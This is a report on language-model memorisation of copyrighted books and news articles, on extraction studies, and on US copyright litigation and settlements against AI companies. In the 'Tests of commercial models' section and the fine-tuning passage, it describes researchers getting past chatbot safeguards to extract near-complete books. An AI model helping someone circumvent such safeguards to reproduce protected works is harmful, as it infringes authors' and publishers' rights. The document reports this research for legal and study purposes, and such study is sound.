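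## How often models reproduce the text they were trained on

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word matches with the news publishers' articles. Researchers have recovered almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a Meta model and from an Anthropic model. The results are compatible because people using a chatbot rarely try to make it reproduce an old text, while the researchers deliberately tried to extract a famous book. Neither result fully shows how much text a model has stored, and that amount matters for the claim that the model is itself an infringing copy.

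### How a passage gets stored

Most training text leaves only general patterns in a model's weights, the internal values that training adjusts. For instance, a model learns that "cat" is more likely than "moon" to follow "the dog barked at the". But a model can also learn to give each next word of a particular passage a very high probability, which researchers call memorisation. Lemley and Cooper explain that the weights then hold enough information to reproduce the passage, although even the model's developers usually cannot say where in the weights it is.

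Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Popular books appear across the web, in full or in quotations. The seven largest models in one study had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that people often quote online. A match between a model's output and a book therefore doesn't always prove that the company copied the book itself. Repetition probably matters for news too, so a model is more likely to memorise a wire story that ran on hundreds of sites than a council report that ran once.

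Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, though not of every book. Developers can partly limit memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data.

### The chance of a word-for-word continuation

To test for memorisation, researchers usually give a model 50 tokens from a text and check whether it produces the next 50 (about 37 words). *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens as the accepted minimum, because a good model will produce shorter phrases by coincidence. The prompt also must not contain the text being tested for, because a chatbot can repeat the first line of *Harry Potter* after a user types it in without having memorised it.

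Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The chance of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 50 per cent, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. At 90 per cent per token, the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so someone would need roughly 200 attempts on average to extract the passage. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 60 per cent. Small differences in the probability per token therefore determine whether a passage is easy or practically impossible to extract.

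Tests that count only exact matches miss copies with trivial changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested a small Meta model on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14 per cent chance of continuing the passage exactly, and at least a 36 per cent chance of continuing it with slight differences or none. The higher figure is more relevant because copyright also covers close copies.

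### Two hundred books and fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of book memorization. The team tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so researchers can directly calculate how likely it is to reproduce a passage instead of prompting it thousands of times.

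The researchers took a 100-token passage at every tenth character of each book, used half of it as the prompt and calculated the chance that the model would produce the other half exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1 per cent. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came near the threshold.

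The results varied enormously. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. It shows how much of each book lies in passages that the model would reproduce in at least 1% of attempts, and how much lies in passages that it would reproduce in at least half.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 |
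|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B (EleutherAI) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Most of the models memorised little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it memorised a few books almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*.

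These tests recover a book in pieces, and the tester has to supply text from the book each time. To see whether Llama 3.1 70B would produce the whole of *Harry Potter* from a single prompt, the researchers gave it the first few words of chapter one and let it continue from its own output. It generated nearly the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2 per cent match to the original. The same prompt and settings produce the same text every time.

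In *Kadrey*, the authors lost partly because tests had extracted no more than about 50 words from any of their books. But Cooper and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Both findings can be true, because a model can reproduce a book 37 words at a time without ever producing a long extract. A judge who is told only the length of the longest extract could therefore badly underestimate how much of the book is in the model.

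The sample is small and not entirely random, since the researchers picked half the books themselves, including many popular ones. They also did not test chatbots, whose further training and other safeguards make them less likely to reproduce training text.

### Tests of commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get past those safeguards in August and September 2025. They tested four commercial models, mostly on books that Llama was known to have memorised, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. From Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet they recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter* and nearly all of *1984*. They recovered 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3, without first having to disable either model's safeguards. Most of their attempts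 on in-copyright books recovered 10 per cent of the text or less.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the most resistant. It produced about 4 per cent of *Harry Potter*, some 3,200 words, then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. More intensive attempts recovered further passages, so the model had stored more than it produced before refusing. The main test recovered nothing that counted as reproduction from *A Game of Thrones*, whose author, George R.R. Martin, is suing OpenAI. GPT-4.1 instead wrote new scenes with Martin's characters and plot. Counts of reproduced text would not include these scenes, but they could still infringe copyright if they are similar enough to the novel. In 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss a claim of that kind.

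*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, which is disputed. The researchers fine-tuned three commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving them a small amount of extra training in expanding plot summaries into full prose. Given summaries of other books, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book's words, even when the extra training had used only Haruki Murakami's novels and the test book was by someone else. Jane Ginsburg and Tuhin Chakrabarty, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the study of AI-written books that Judge Stein barred the authors from using.

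Cooper considers the headline figure invalid. It counts any run of five matching words, such as "two cups on the table", collected from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The summaries were also about half as long as the excerpts and may have leaked some of the author's wording. Cooper decided to publish the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper in court.

The paper's breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests across different authors, 77 per cent of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words, and only 6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Since the models matched just under half of an average book, the long runs cover roughly 3 per cent of it. But Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine, and for a few books they are extensive. In GPT-4o, these runs covered 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

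Cooper also says the paper lacks the control tests needed to rule out coincidence. One version includes two such tests, which compare the test books with unrelated text and put the chance level well below the main results. These tests cannot rule out leaks from the summaries. Better evidence against leaks is that fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches from similar summaries, though Liu and colleagues tried this on only one novel.

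They also found that the original version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model readily reproduced books, while the chatbot version hardly did. Fine-tuning the chatbot version brought most of the text back. Chatbot training can therefore stop a model from reproducing a book without removing the book from its weights.

### The rival figures in In re OpenAI

All the figures in this table come from OpenAI's September 2026 motion against the news publishers, including those it attributes to their experts.

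| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim matches, or 0.00012% |
| Several analyses of regurgitation rates | Publishers' experts | 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| Over 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 random articles | OpenAI's expert | No matches |
| Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | 2.3% of the text on average |
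| Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Partial text from under 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The two sides hardly disagree about how often models reproduce text in ordinary use. The longest matches OpenAI reports were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models, so even a tiny rate can add up. At 24 matches in 20 million conversations, a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 matches, counting only these publishers' articles.

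If the works tested with the 250 million prompts number in the millions, a share close to 2.6 per cent means tens of thousands of articles. The average extract would be short, at most about 44 words from a 1,000-word article, but some articles could have come out nearly whole.

The publishers filed the full version of their October brief under seal, so not all their evidence is public. PayAuthors' summary of the brief gives no competing count of regurgitation. The publishers argue instead that OpenAI copied their articles whole, for the same purpose of delivering news, and that the defendants' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalise without news content. If the publishers are right, the training copies infringe even if ChatGPT never repeats a sentence. OpenAI again relied on the 24 matches when it replied to the publishers' own motion, which concerns only training, according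 to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

The publishers have a better reply to the chat logs, which are good evidence of what users have received but much weaker evidence of what is in the model's weights. OpenAI says it has built safeguards against regurgitation and trained its models to refuse requests for old articles. A filter that blocks a matching passage before the user sees it may also keep that passage out of the count. Conversations from before OpenAI introduced such a filter would be a better guide to what the model tends to write, but OpenAI's motion gives only one rate for the whole sample.

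### What each kind of evidence can prove

Regurgitation in a real conversation can infringe copyright even if training is fair use. On OpenAI's figures, the publishers could win such claims over a small number of short extracts, and OpenAI would argue that 29 words are too few to matter. Responsibility may depend on how someone got the model to produce the text. Cooper and colleagues think the case against the developer is stronger when a simple prompt is enough than when someone, such as a plaintiff's lawyer, runs thousands of prompts to get one match.

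Adversarial tests matter mainly to the fair use defence for training. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit allowed the scanning partly because the public could see so little of each book. The plaintiffs' researchers in that case extracted 16 per cent of a book from Google's snippets, and OpenAI points out that 4.4 per cent is much less. This is a good argument about the average article, but it has little bearing on a book that comes out almost whole. The comparison is also limited because Google chose exactly what its snippets displayed.

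The court in the Google case also dismissed the fear that hackers might break in and steal the scans. Cooper and colleagues think extraction makes this fear harder to dismiss for AI, since someone can recover parts of some books by "hacking" the model. But they doubt that many people will do this when there are easier ways to pirate a book. Ahmed and colleagues spent about $120 to recover *Harry Potter* from Claude. Extracting it from Gemini cost under $3, but nearly a quarter of the book was missing. Extraction this expensive or incomplete is unlikely to reduce publishers' sales much.

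Evidence that a model reproduces its training text could still hurt an AI company that relies on its safeguards. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude's filter had let any infringing answers through. Later tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that a determined user could get past the safeguards, so future plaintiffs have a reason to contest whether they work.

### Whether the model is itself a copy

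In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model that had memorised song lyrics was itself a copy of them. No US court has yet decided whether the same is true of a model that has memorised a book.

The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed". People must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from the object, with a machine if necessary. A compressed music file therefore counts as a copy, even though it looks nothing like the song and has lost some of the sound. One can argue similarly that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, because its weights stay the same between prompts and a few words are enough to get the book back. The Copyright Office has also said that a work contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, although Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case for this.

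AI companies can cite early rulings that rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of every book it was trained on. In 2023, Judge Chhabria called that claim "nonsensical" as applied to Meta's models. That seems right about *Sandman Slim*, which nobody has managed to extract from a model, but the ruling did not address books that a model can reproduce.

A more basic objection is that a model can produce a text without containing it. Microsoft Word has every letter needed for *Harry Potter* but does not contain the novel. Lemley and Cooper answer that a Word user would have to type the whole book to get it out, whereas Llama needs only the opening. How much of the text the user has to supply is a sensible test of whether a model contains it, and it explains why the same model can contain one novel and not another.

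The test is less helpful for a book that a model reproduces only once in 1,000 attempts, though the result may depend on the extraction method. Software that searches for the most likely continuation can often find a passage on the first attempt, even when random sampling would find it only once in 1,000. As these methods improve, companies may find it harder to argue that their models reproduce a text only by chance.

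Adi Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting a work from a model doesn't prove the model stored it, because the prompt and the tester's knowledge contribute too much to the output. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the recognisable image appears only after someone interprets the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system draws the picture from the scan, while the language model writes out the passage itself, and that a proper test rules out the prompt as the source. Their reply is convincing when a model reproduces a 300-page book from a prompt of a few words, but less so when a short passage appears only after a long and carefully chosen prompt.

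Even if the model is a copy, Cooper and colleagues think the company would have a strong fair use argument if it kept the model on its own servers and the model produced only new text. They think the argument would be weaker if the company sold the model or released it for download. They estimate that by mid-2025 people had downloaded Llama 3.1 70B at least a million times, perhaps getting a copy of *Harry Potter* with it each time. An order to stop distributing such a model could cost the company more than statutory damages, which would not grow with every download.

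The news publishers have a harder case to make than J.K. Rowling would. Based on OpenAI's figures, a court could find fragments of a small minority of their articles in the GPT models. It would then have to decide whether 40 or so words from an article are enough to make the model a copy of it. The publishers would have a much better claim only for articles that the models can reproduce nearly whole.

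## How legal uncertainty shapes which suits are brought and how they end

News publishers would struggle to show that OpenAI's models contain most of their articles, and two California judges have held that training on books is fair use. Publishers have therefore added claims over pirated books, retrieval and missing copyright notices, which could succeed even if training is lawful. Doubt about the training claim has changed what publishers sue over more than it has deterred them from suing. The number of US suits roughly tripled in the year after the two rulings, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies even though it had won on training.

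### The number of suits

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks copyright suits against AI companies, counted 47 in the US in August 2025 (in an update to *Master list of lawsuits v. AI*, 2024), 85 in February 2026 (*Map of AI copyright lawsuits*, 2026) and 139 as of 31 August 2026 (*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, 2026). The February map also listed 27 suits in other countries. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey with a higher US total, above 150.

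Publishers of news and reference works, including Ziff Davis, U.S. News & World Report and Encyclopaedia Britannica, brought at least 11 of the 139 suits. The other plaintiffs include book authors, record companies, musicians and voice actors. The totals are a crude measure because a class action over hundreds of thousands of books counts the same as one newsroom's complaint.

In Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* (2025), Angela Dunning, who represented Meta in *Kadrey*, said there had been "no let-up" in new suits. Two defeats on training did not slow copyright owners down, which suggests they were not simply waiting for better odds. The Anthropic settlement is one obvious reason they kept suing, and approaching filing deadlines may be another.

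### Claims over pirated books

Judge Alsup's ruling gave book authors a claim that can succeed even if training is fair use. The authors suing OpenAI soon placed more emphasis on OpenAI's downloads from pirate libraries. OpenAI objected that they were adding a new claim, which a May 2025 order had forbidden. Judge Stein disagreed that October, because the authors had already pleaded the underlying facts and had changed only their legal theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

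On 5 May 2026 five large publishers (Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill) and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in New York, seeking to represent a class of copyright owners. They allege that Meta took more than 267 terabytes of copyrighted material from pirate sites, hid its internet addresses while doing so, stripped out copyright notices and, on Zuckerberg's instructions, abandoned licensing talks. Holland & Knight's *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices In Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (2026) explains how the publishers built the complaint around the earlier rulings. The piracy allegations follow *Bartz*. The publishers also say Meta's Llama models write full-length scientific papers, replacement textbook chapters and study guides, which is meant to supply the evidence of market harm missing in *Kadrey*.

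These publishers can argue more strongly than most novelists that AI output substitutes for their books, since a student may not care who wrote a chemistry study guide. However, much of what a textbook teaches is fact, which copyright doesn't protect. The publishers may also benefit from suing in New York, where the judge has to follow *Texaco*, a case about journal articles, and *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, which one of them won.

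A piracy claim is still far from certain to succeed. Judge Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of its training. In July 2026 he refused to let the *Kadrey* authors appeal that part of his ruling early, according to the copyright blog Copyhype (2026). The Ninth Circuit will therefore not settle his disagreement with Alsup soon.

News publishers have looked for a similar claim about how OpenAI obtained their articles, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes one in their September 2026 motion. OpenAI got more than 1.8 million Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes texts for language research. The licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development. If OpenAI used the articles to build a commercial product, the Times can argue that OpenAI broke the licence, whatever the court decides about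 articles collected from the open web.

### Retrieval and output claims

Perplexity sells an AI search service that answers questions from web pages, so a publisher can sue it without challenging how anyone trained a model. The Wall Street Journal's publisher Dow Jones, the Chicago Tribune, Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times have all done so. According to Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*, the publishers suing Cohere complain of word-for-word copies and long excerpts as well as summaries, and Judge McMahon allowed their case to proceed in November 2025.

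Claims over summaries depend heavily on how closely the summary follows the article. Seven months before McMahon's ruling, Judge Stein, who sits in the same court, dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit that publishes Mother Jones, over what the Center called abridgements of its articles. In *Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), he held that the examples in the complaint were not similar enough to the originals to infringe. Publishers now have a good reason to leave summaries that only list the facts out of their complaints.

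In the OpenAI litigation, the dispute over retrieval concerns Browse, ChatGPT's web-browsing feature. OpenAI argues that it had the publishers' implied permission to copy pages until they blocked its crawler. It announced in March 2023 that the crawler would obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner does not want crawlers to visit. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, PPC Land reports, but the newspaper did not fully block the crawler until April 2024. The defence is clever for that first year, but it does not cover copies OpenAI made after a publisher had told it to stop.

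Ziff Davis tried to use robots.txt the other way, claiming that a crawler that ignored the file broke a law against getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Stein rejected this claim in December 2025, in the first ruling on the point in an AI copyright case, according to Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. He let Ziff Davis pursue claims over ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a notice can show what an owner permits without working as a lock. But together they would leave publishers responsible for posting a notice that crawlers could ignore without breaking that law.

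The publishers have also lost one way to hold OpenAI and Microsoft responsible for outputs. They had argued that if users were the ones infringing, the companies had materially contributed by supplying the tool and the text. Judge Stein allowed this claim in April 2025, but the publishers dropped it after the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of liability in *Cox v. Sony*. The Times and the Daily News group asked to replace it with theories that Microsoft had induced infringement or tailored its product to infringement. Stein refused in August 2026 because they had shown no good reason for raising the theories so late, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) explains.

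Microsoft (2026) has since asked Stein to apply *Cox* to the claims of the book authors, who never sought to amend their complaint. Publishers can still argue that the companies themselves make the infringing copy when a chatbot answers, and the Times has separately pleaded that Microsoft controlled and profited from infringement.

### Claims over missing bylines and copyright notices

A US publisher generally has to register a work before it can sue for infringement, and many online newsrooms never registered their articles. A claim over copyright management information (CMI), such as bylines, titles and copyright notices, doesn't require registration. The statute allows $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so a small newsroom could in theory recover a lot of money without asking a court to decide whether training is fair use.

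Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites, sued OpenAI in February 2024 for removing copyright management information (CMI) from their articles. Judge McMahon dismissed the suit in November for lack of standing because they had not shown the kind of real injury a federal court requires (JURIST, *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI*, 2024). The Intercept had more success with a similar claim. Judge Jed Rakoff held in February 2025 that removing CMI injures a property right much as ordinary copyright infringement does, and Judge Stein agreed in April.

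Stein still dismissed the Times's CMI claim. The Times had argued that OpenAI must have removed bylines and copyright notices before training, because ChatGPT's excerpts lacked them. Stein pointed out that an excerpt might lack a byline even if the stored article had one. The Daily News group gave more detail, naming two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that OpenAI allegedly used to extract text from web pages, and explaining how they drop copyright notices. Stein let its claim against OpenAI proceed, along with the Center for Investigative Reporting's, but dismissed all the CMI claims against Microsoft.

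OpenAI now has a strong answer on intent, which the statute requires. Most of a raw web page is code, and OpenAI says its scripts removed everything except readable text, so any loss of copyright notices was a side effect. It cites *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a 2026 Second Circuit decision that Stein has to follow, to argue that uniform processing of this kind does not show intent. If OpenAI is right about *McGucken*, newsrooms that have not registered their articles could lose the one claim that suited them.

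| Claim | Plaintiffs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading pirated books | Authors suing OpenAI | Stein let it proceed, October 2025 |
| Summaries of articles | Publishers suing Cohere | McMahon let it proceed, November 2025 |
| Summaries of articles | Center for Investigative Reporting | Stein dismissed it, April 2025 |
| Removing CMI | Raw Story and AlterNet | McMahon dismissed it, November 2024 |
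| Removing CMI | The Intercept | Rakoff found standing, February 2025; OpenAI is seeking judgment against it |
| Removing CMI | Daily News group and Center for Investigative Reporting | Stein let it proceed against OpenAI only, April 2025 |
| Removing CMI | New York Times | Stein dismissed it, April 2025 |
| Taking "hot news", an older claim over time-sensitive reporting | New York Times and Daily News group | Stein dismissed it, April 2025 |
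| Ignoring robots.txt | Ziff Davis | Stein dismissed it, December 2025 |
| Contributing to users' infringement | News publishers suing OpenAI | Stein dismissed it after *Cox*, August 2026 |
| Trademark dilution | New York Times, Daily News group and Ziff Davis | The publishers dropped it and Stein dismissed it, August 2026 |

The training claim has outlasted many of the claims publishers added to it. When OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to dismiss parts of the first three news suits, they did not challenge the claim that recent copying for training infringed copyright. That claim has reached summary judgment, where fair use will probably decide it.

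### Registration and deadlines

A publisher that registers its works late can still sue, but it usually can't recover statutory damages or attorney's fees. The Times says it owns more than 10 million registered works. A newsroom with none has much less leverage against OpenAI, even if its journalism is just as useful for training a model.

Publishers also have only three years to sue. In the Second Circuit, the period starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care. OpenAI argued that the Times had sued too late over the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3. It pointed out that a Times reporter had written in November 2020 that OpenAI had analysed nearly a trillion words from the internet. Judge Stein thought the reporter's statement fell well short of showing that the paper knew OpenAI had copied its articles, but he let OpenAI raise the defence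 again if it found better evidence.

Waiting has become riskier since then, because the suits have made the accusations against the AI companies public. A publisher that first learned of OpenAI's copying from the Times's complaint of 27 December 2023 would have until late December 2026 to sue over it. Copying for a later model would start a new three-year period. The five publishers sued Meta about two months before the third anniversary of the *Kadrey* complaint, which accused Meta of training on pirated books. They may have had other reasons for the timing, but suing after that anniversary would have given Meta an easy argument that they had missed the deadline.

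### What the Times is spending

The Times reported spending $4.6 million on AI litigation in the third quarter of 2024 (TheWrap, *New York Times Adds 260,000 Digital Subs, Boosts Profits by 19.6%*) and $2.4 million in the same quarter of 2025 (PPC Land, *New York Times adds 460,000 subscribers in Q3 2025 earnings*). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $3.8 million, about 3 per cent of its operating profit of $121.9 million (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*). If those three quarters are typical, the Times has spent roughly $40 million since the start of 2024, about as much as Amazon pays it in fees over two years.

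Part of the cost comes from proving millions of separate acts of copying. The Times and the Daily News group want judgment without trial only for articles where at least 80 per cent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A jury would have to consider the other articles. Publishers have also needed experts to search chat logs and run millions of prompts, work that a local newspaper could not pay for alone.

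Whether the suit is worth $40 million in legal costs depends on how damages are counted as well as on fair use. The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles. At the statutory minimum of $750 each, the award would be $4.5 billion, so even a 1 per cent chance of winning would be worth about $45 million, more than the legal costs. But a court may decide that each newspaper issue counts as one work. The articles date from 1928 to 2024, and a daily paper would have published about 35,000 issues in that time. At $750 an issue, the total would be about $27 million, probably less than the Times has spent. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages are counted per article. For a plaintiff with an archive this large, that question may matter nearly as much as whether training is fair use.

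### The Bartz settlement

Three authors could afford to sue Anthropic because their lawyers paid the costs in return for a share of any recovery. The suit became a serious financial threat when Judge Alsup certified it as a class action, which let the authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in certain pirated books. The class covered books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent identifying number and whose copyright was registered within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download of the book or fall within three months of publication. These limits let every class member seek statutory damages and made the owners easier to find.

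Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, and the two sides had finished their written arguments on that request when they agreed to settle in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each. It will pay in four instalments ending in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026).

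By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works covered by the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement. The owners of only 1,802 works validly opted out by the deadline. Some owners have decided to sue for more on their own. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) names the journalist John Carreyrou and the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul as examples of plaintiffs with separate suits.

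The authors' lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million. The judge considered even the lower figure a windfall and awarded them $101,561,111, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *Bartz v. Anthropic granted final approval by the court* (2026). She also set aside about $21 million for expenses. That leaves roughly $2,850 for each listed work, or about $3,130 if the money is divided only among the works claimed by April. Authors and publishers then divide the payment under their contracts or a default split.

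Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners gave up claims over its past downloading, copying and training, but kept any claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement therefore gives Anthropic no licence to train on these books in future. The company also told the court that it had not used the pirated collections to train any model it released commercially. For both reasons, $3,100 is a poor guide to what a training licence would cost.

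The class excluded every book without a timely US registration, which left many owners with nothing. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, about 15 for every work on the list, though duplicates may account for some of the gap. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, objected. The judge replied that owners of unlisted books could still sue separately. They can, but without statutory damages few would find it worth suing over one book.

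### Why a company that expects to win may settle

The table shows what Anthropic might have owed for the works on the list.

| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

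A company with a 90 per cent chance of winning that would owe $30,000 a work if it lost, or $14.5 billion in total, has an expected loss of about $1.45 billion. A company with a 98 per cent chance of winning that faced the maximum of $150,000 a work would have the same expected loss. Either could reasonably pay almost as much as Anthropic did to settle, before counting its legal fees or the danger that a single verdict would bankrupt it.

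Anthropic was in a worse position than these imaginary companies, because Alsup had already held that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. It could still hope to break up the class on appeal or persuade a jury to award the minimum of $750 a work, which would have come to less than a quarter of the settlement. The authors faced a risk too, since they could have won at trial and received far less than the settlement paid.

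The enormous totals at the bottom of the table are also less likely than the damages allowed by the statute would imply. Courts have warned that statutory damages on this scale for a large class might violate the constitutional right to due process, and the judge gave this as one reason for the authors to settle. If no court would have upheld more than $5 billion, a company with a 90 per cent chance of winning should have offered closer to $500 million.

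Class certification affects a company's decision to settle more than the odds on fair use do. A suit over ten books could cost a company at most $1.5 million in statutory damages, one thousandth of the Anthropic settlement. If the owners of all 1,802 works excluded from that settlement sued and won the maximum, they would receive about $270 million. A company facing separate suits of that size can afford to let the courts decide.

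### Suing, licensing or waiting

Some publishers have sued one AI company while licensing their work to another. The Times has sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity but licenses its work to Amazon. News Corp made a deal with OpenAI, and its subsidiary Dow Jones is suing Perplexity. The Associated Press and Axel Springer agreed to license their work in 2023, when AI companies had no favourable ruling on training to cite in negotiations.

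A licence gives a publisher guaranteed income and, often, links to its site or access to the AI company's technology. It may also help other publishers in court by showing that a market for training licences exists. But a publisher that signs before the courts rule may sell too cheaply, and one that refuses may find no buyers for its archive if publishers lose in court. Licences that last only a few years reduce both risks.

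Waiting lets a publisher learn from suits that others pay for. Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in April 2025, sixteen months after the Times. The five publishers suing Meta waited longer still, and could draft their complaint to avoid the problems raised by both California rulings. A small newspaper may never spend its own money on a suit, hoping instead that a Times victory will lead AI companies to offer everyone licences. But by the time of any such victory, the newspaper's own claim may have expired under the three-year limit on copyright suits.

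### Money and bargaining power

These choices could have less to do with copyright doctrine than with who can pay for a lawsuit, but the two are connected. In a hypothetical case, a publisher has a 30 per cent chance of winning $100 million, and a trial would cost each side $15 million. On average, suing would gain the publisher $15 million and cost the AI company $45 million, so both would be better off settling for an amount in between. If the publisher's chance of winning falls to 15 per cent, its average gain from suing is zero, and the company has much less reason to make an offer.

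A smaller publisher with a $10 million claim and the same legal costs would expect to lose money by suing even with a 90 per cent chance of winning, unless the court was likely to make the company pay the publisher's lawyers. Settling the law on fair use would change very little for this publisher. It needs a class action, a group of publishers to share the costs, or lawyers willing to work for a share of the proceeds. The Daily News suit combines eight newspapers, which can share lawyers and experts.

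A publisher's budget does not fully explain whether it sues. The Intercept, Raw Story and the Center for Investigative Reporting are much poorer than the Times, yet all three sued OpenAI within six months of the Times's suit. The Intercept and Raw Story relied on claims about copyright management information, which newsrooms can bring without having registered their articles. Their choice of claim reflects the registration rules more clearly than their budgets.

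Bargaining power explains better than legal uncertainty why the same publisher sues one company and licenses to another. The Times faces the same legal uncertainty about training whether it deals with OpenAI or Amazon, so the difference probably lies in price, timing and what each company wanted to do with the Times's journalism. News Corp's choices also fit the law, however, because Perplexity's service needs only retrieval, and publishers have a stronger claim over retrieval than over training.

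The Anthropic settlement is the best evidence that rulings affect how suits end. The company had fought the authors' suit for about a year, then agreed to pay within about two months of the ruling on its pirated library. That ruling and the class certification had greatly increased what it could lose.

OpenAI has kept fighting the Times even though it faces larger possible damages than Anthropic did. No court has ruled against OpenAI on fair use, and a settlement with the Times would be much harder to limit to past conduct. Every other publisher would ask for similar terms. OpenAI may therefore prefer to spend heavily on a case it thinks it can win, even if settling with the Times alone would cost less.
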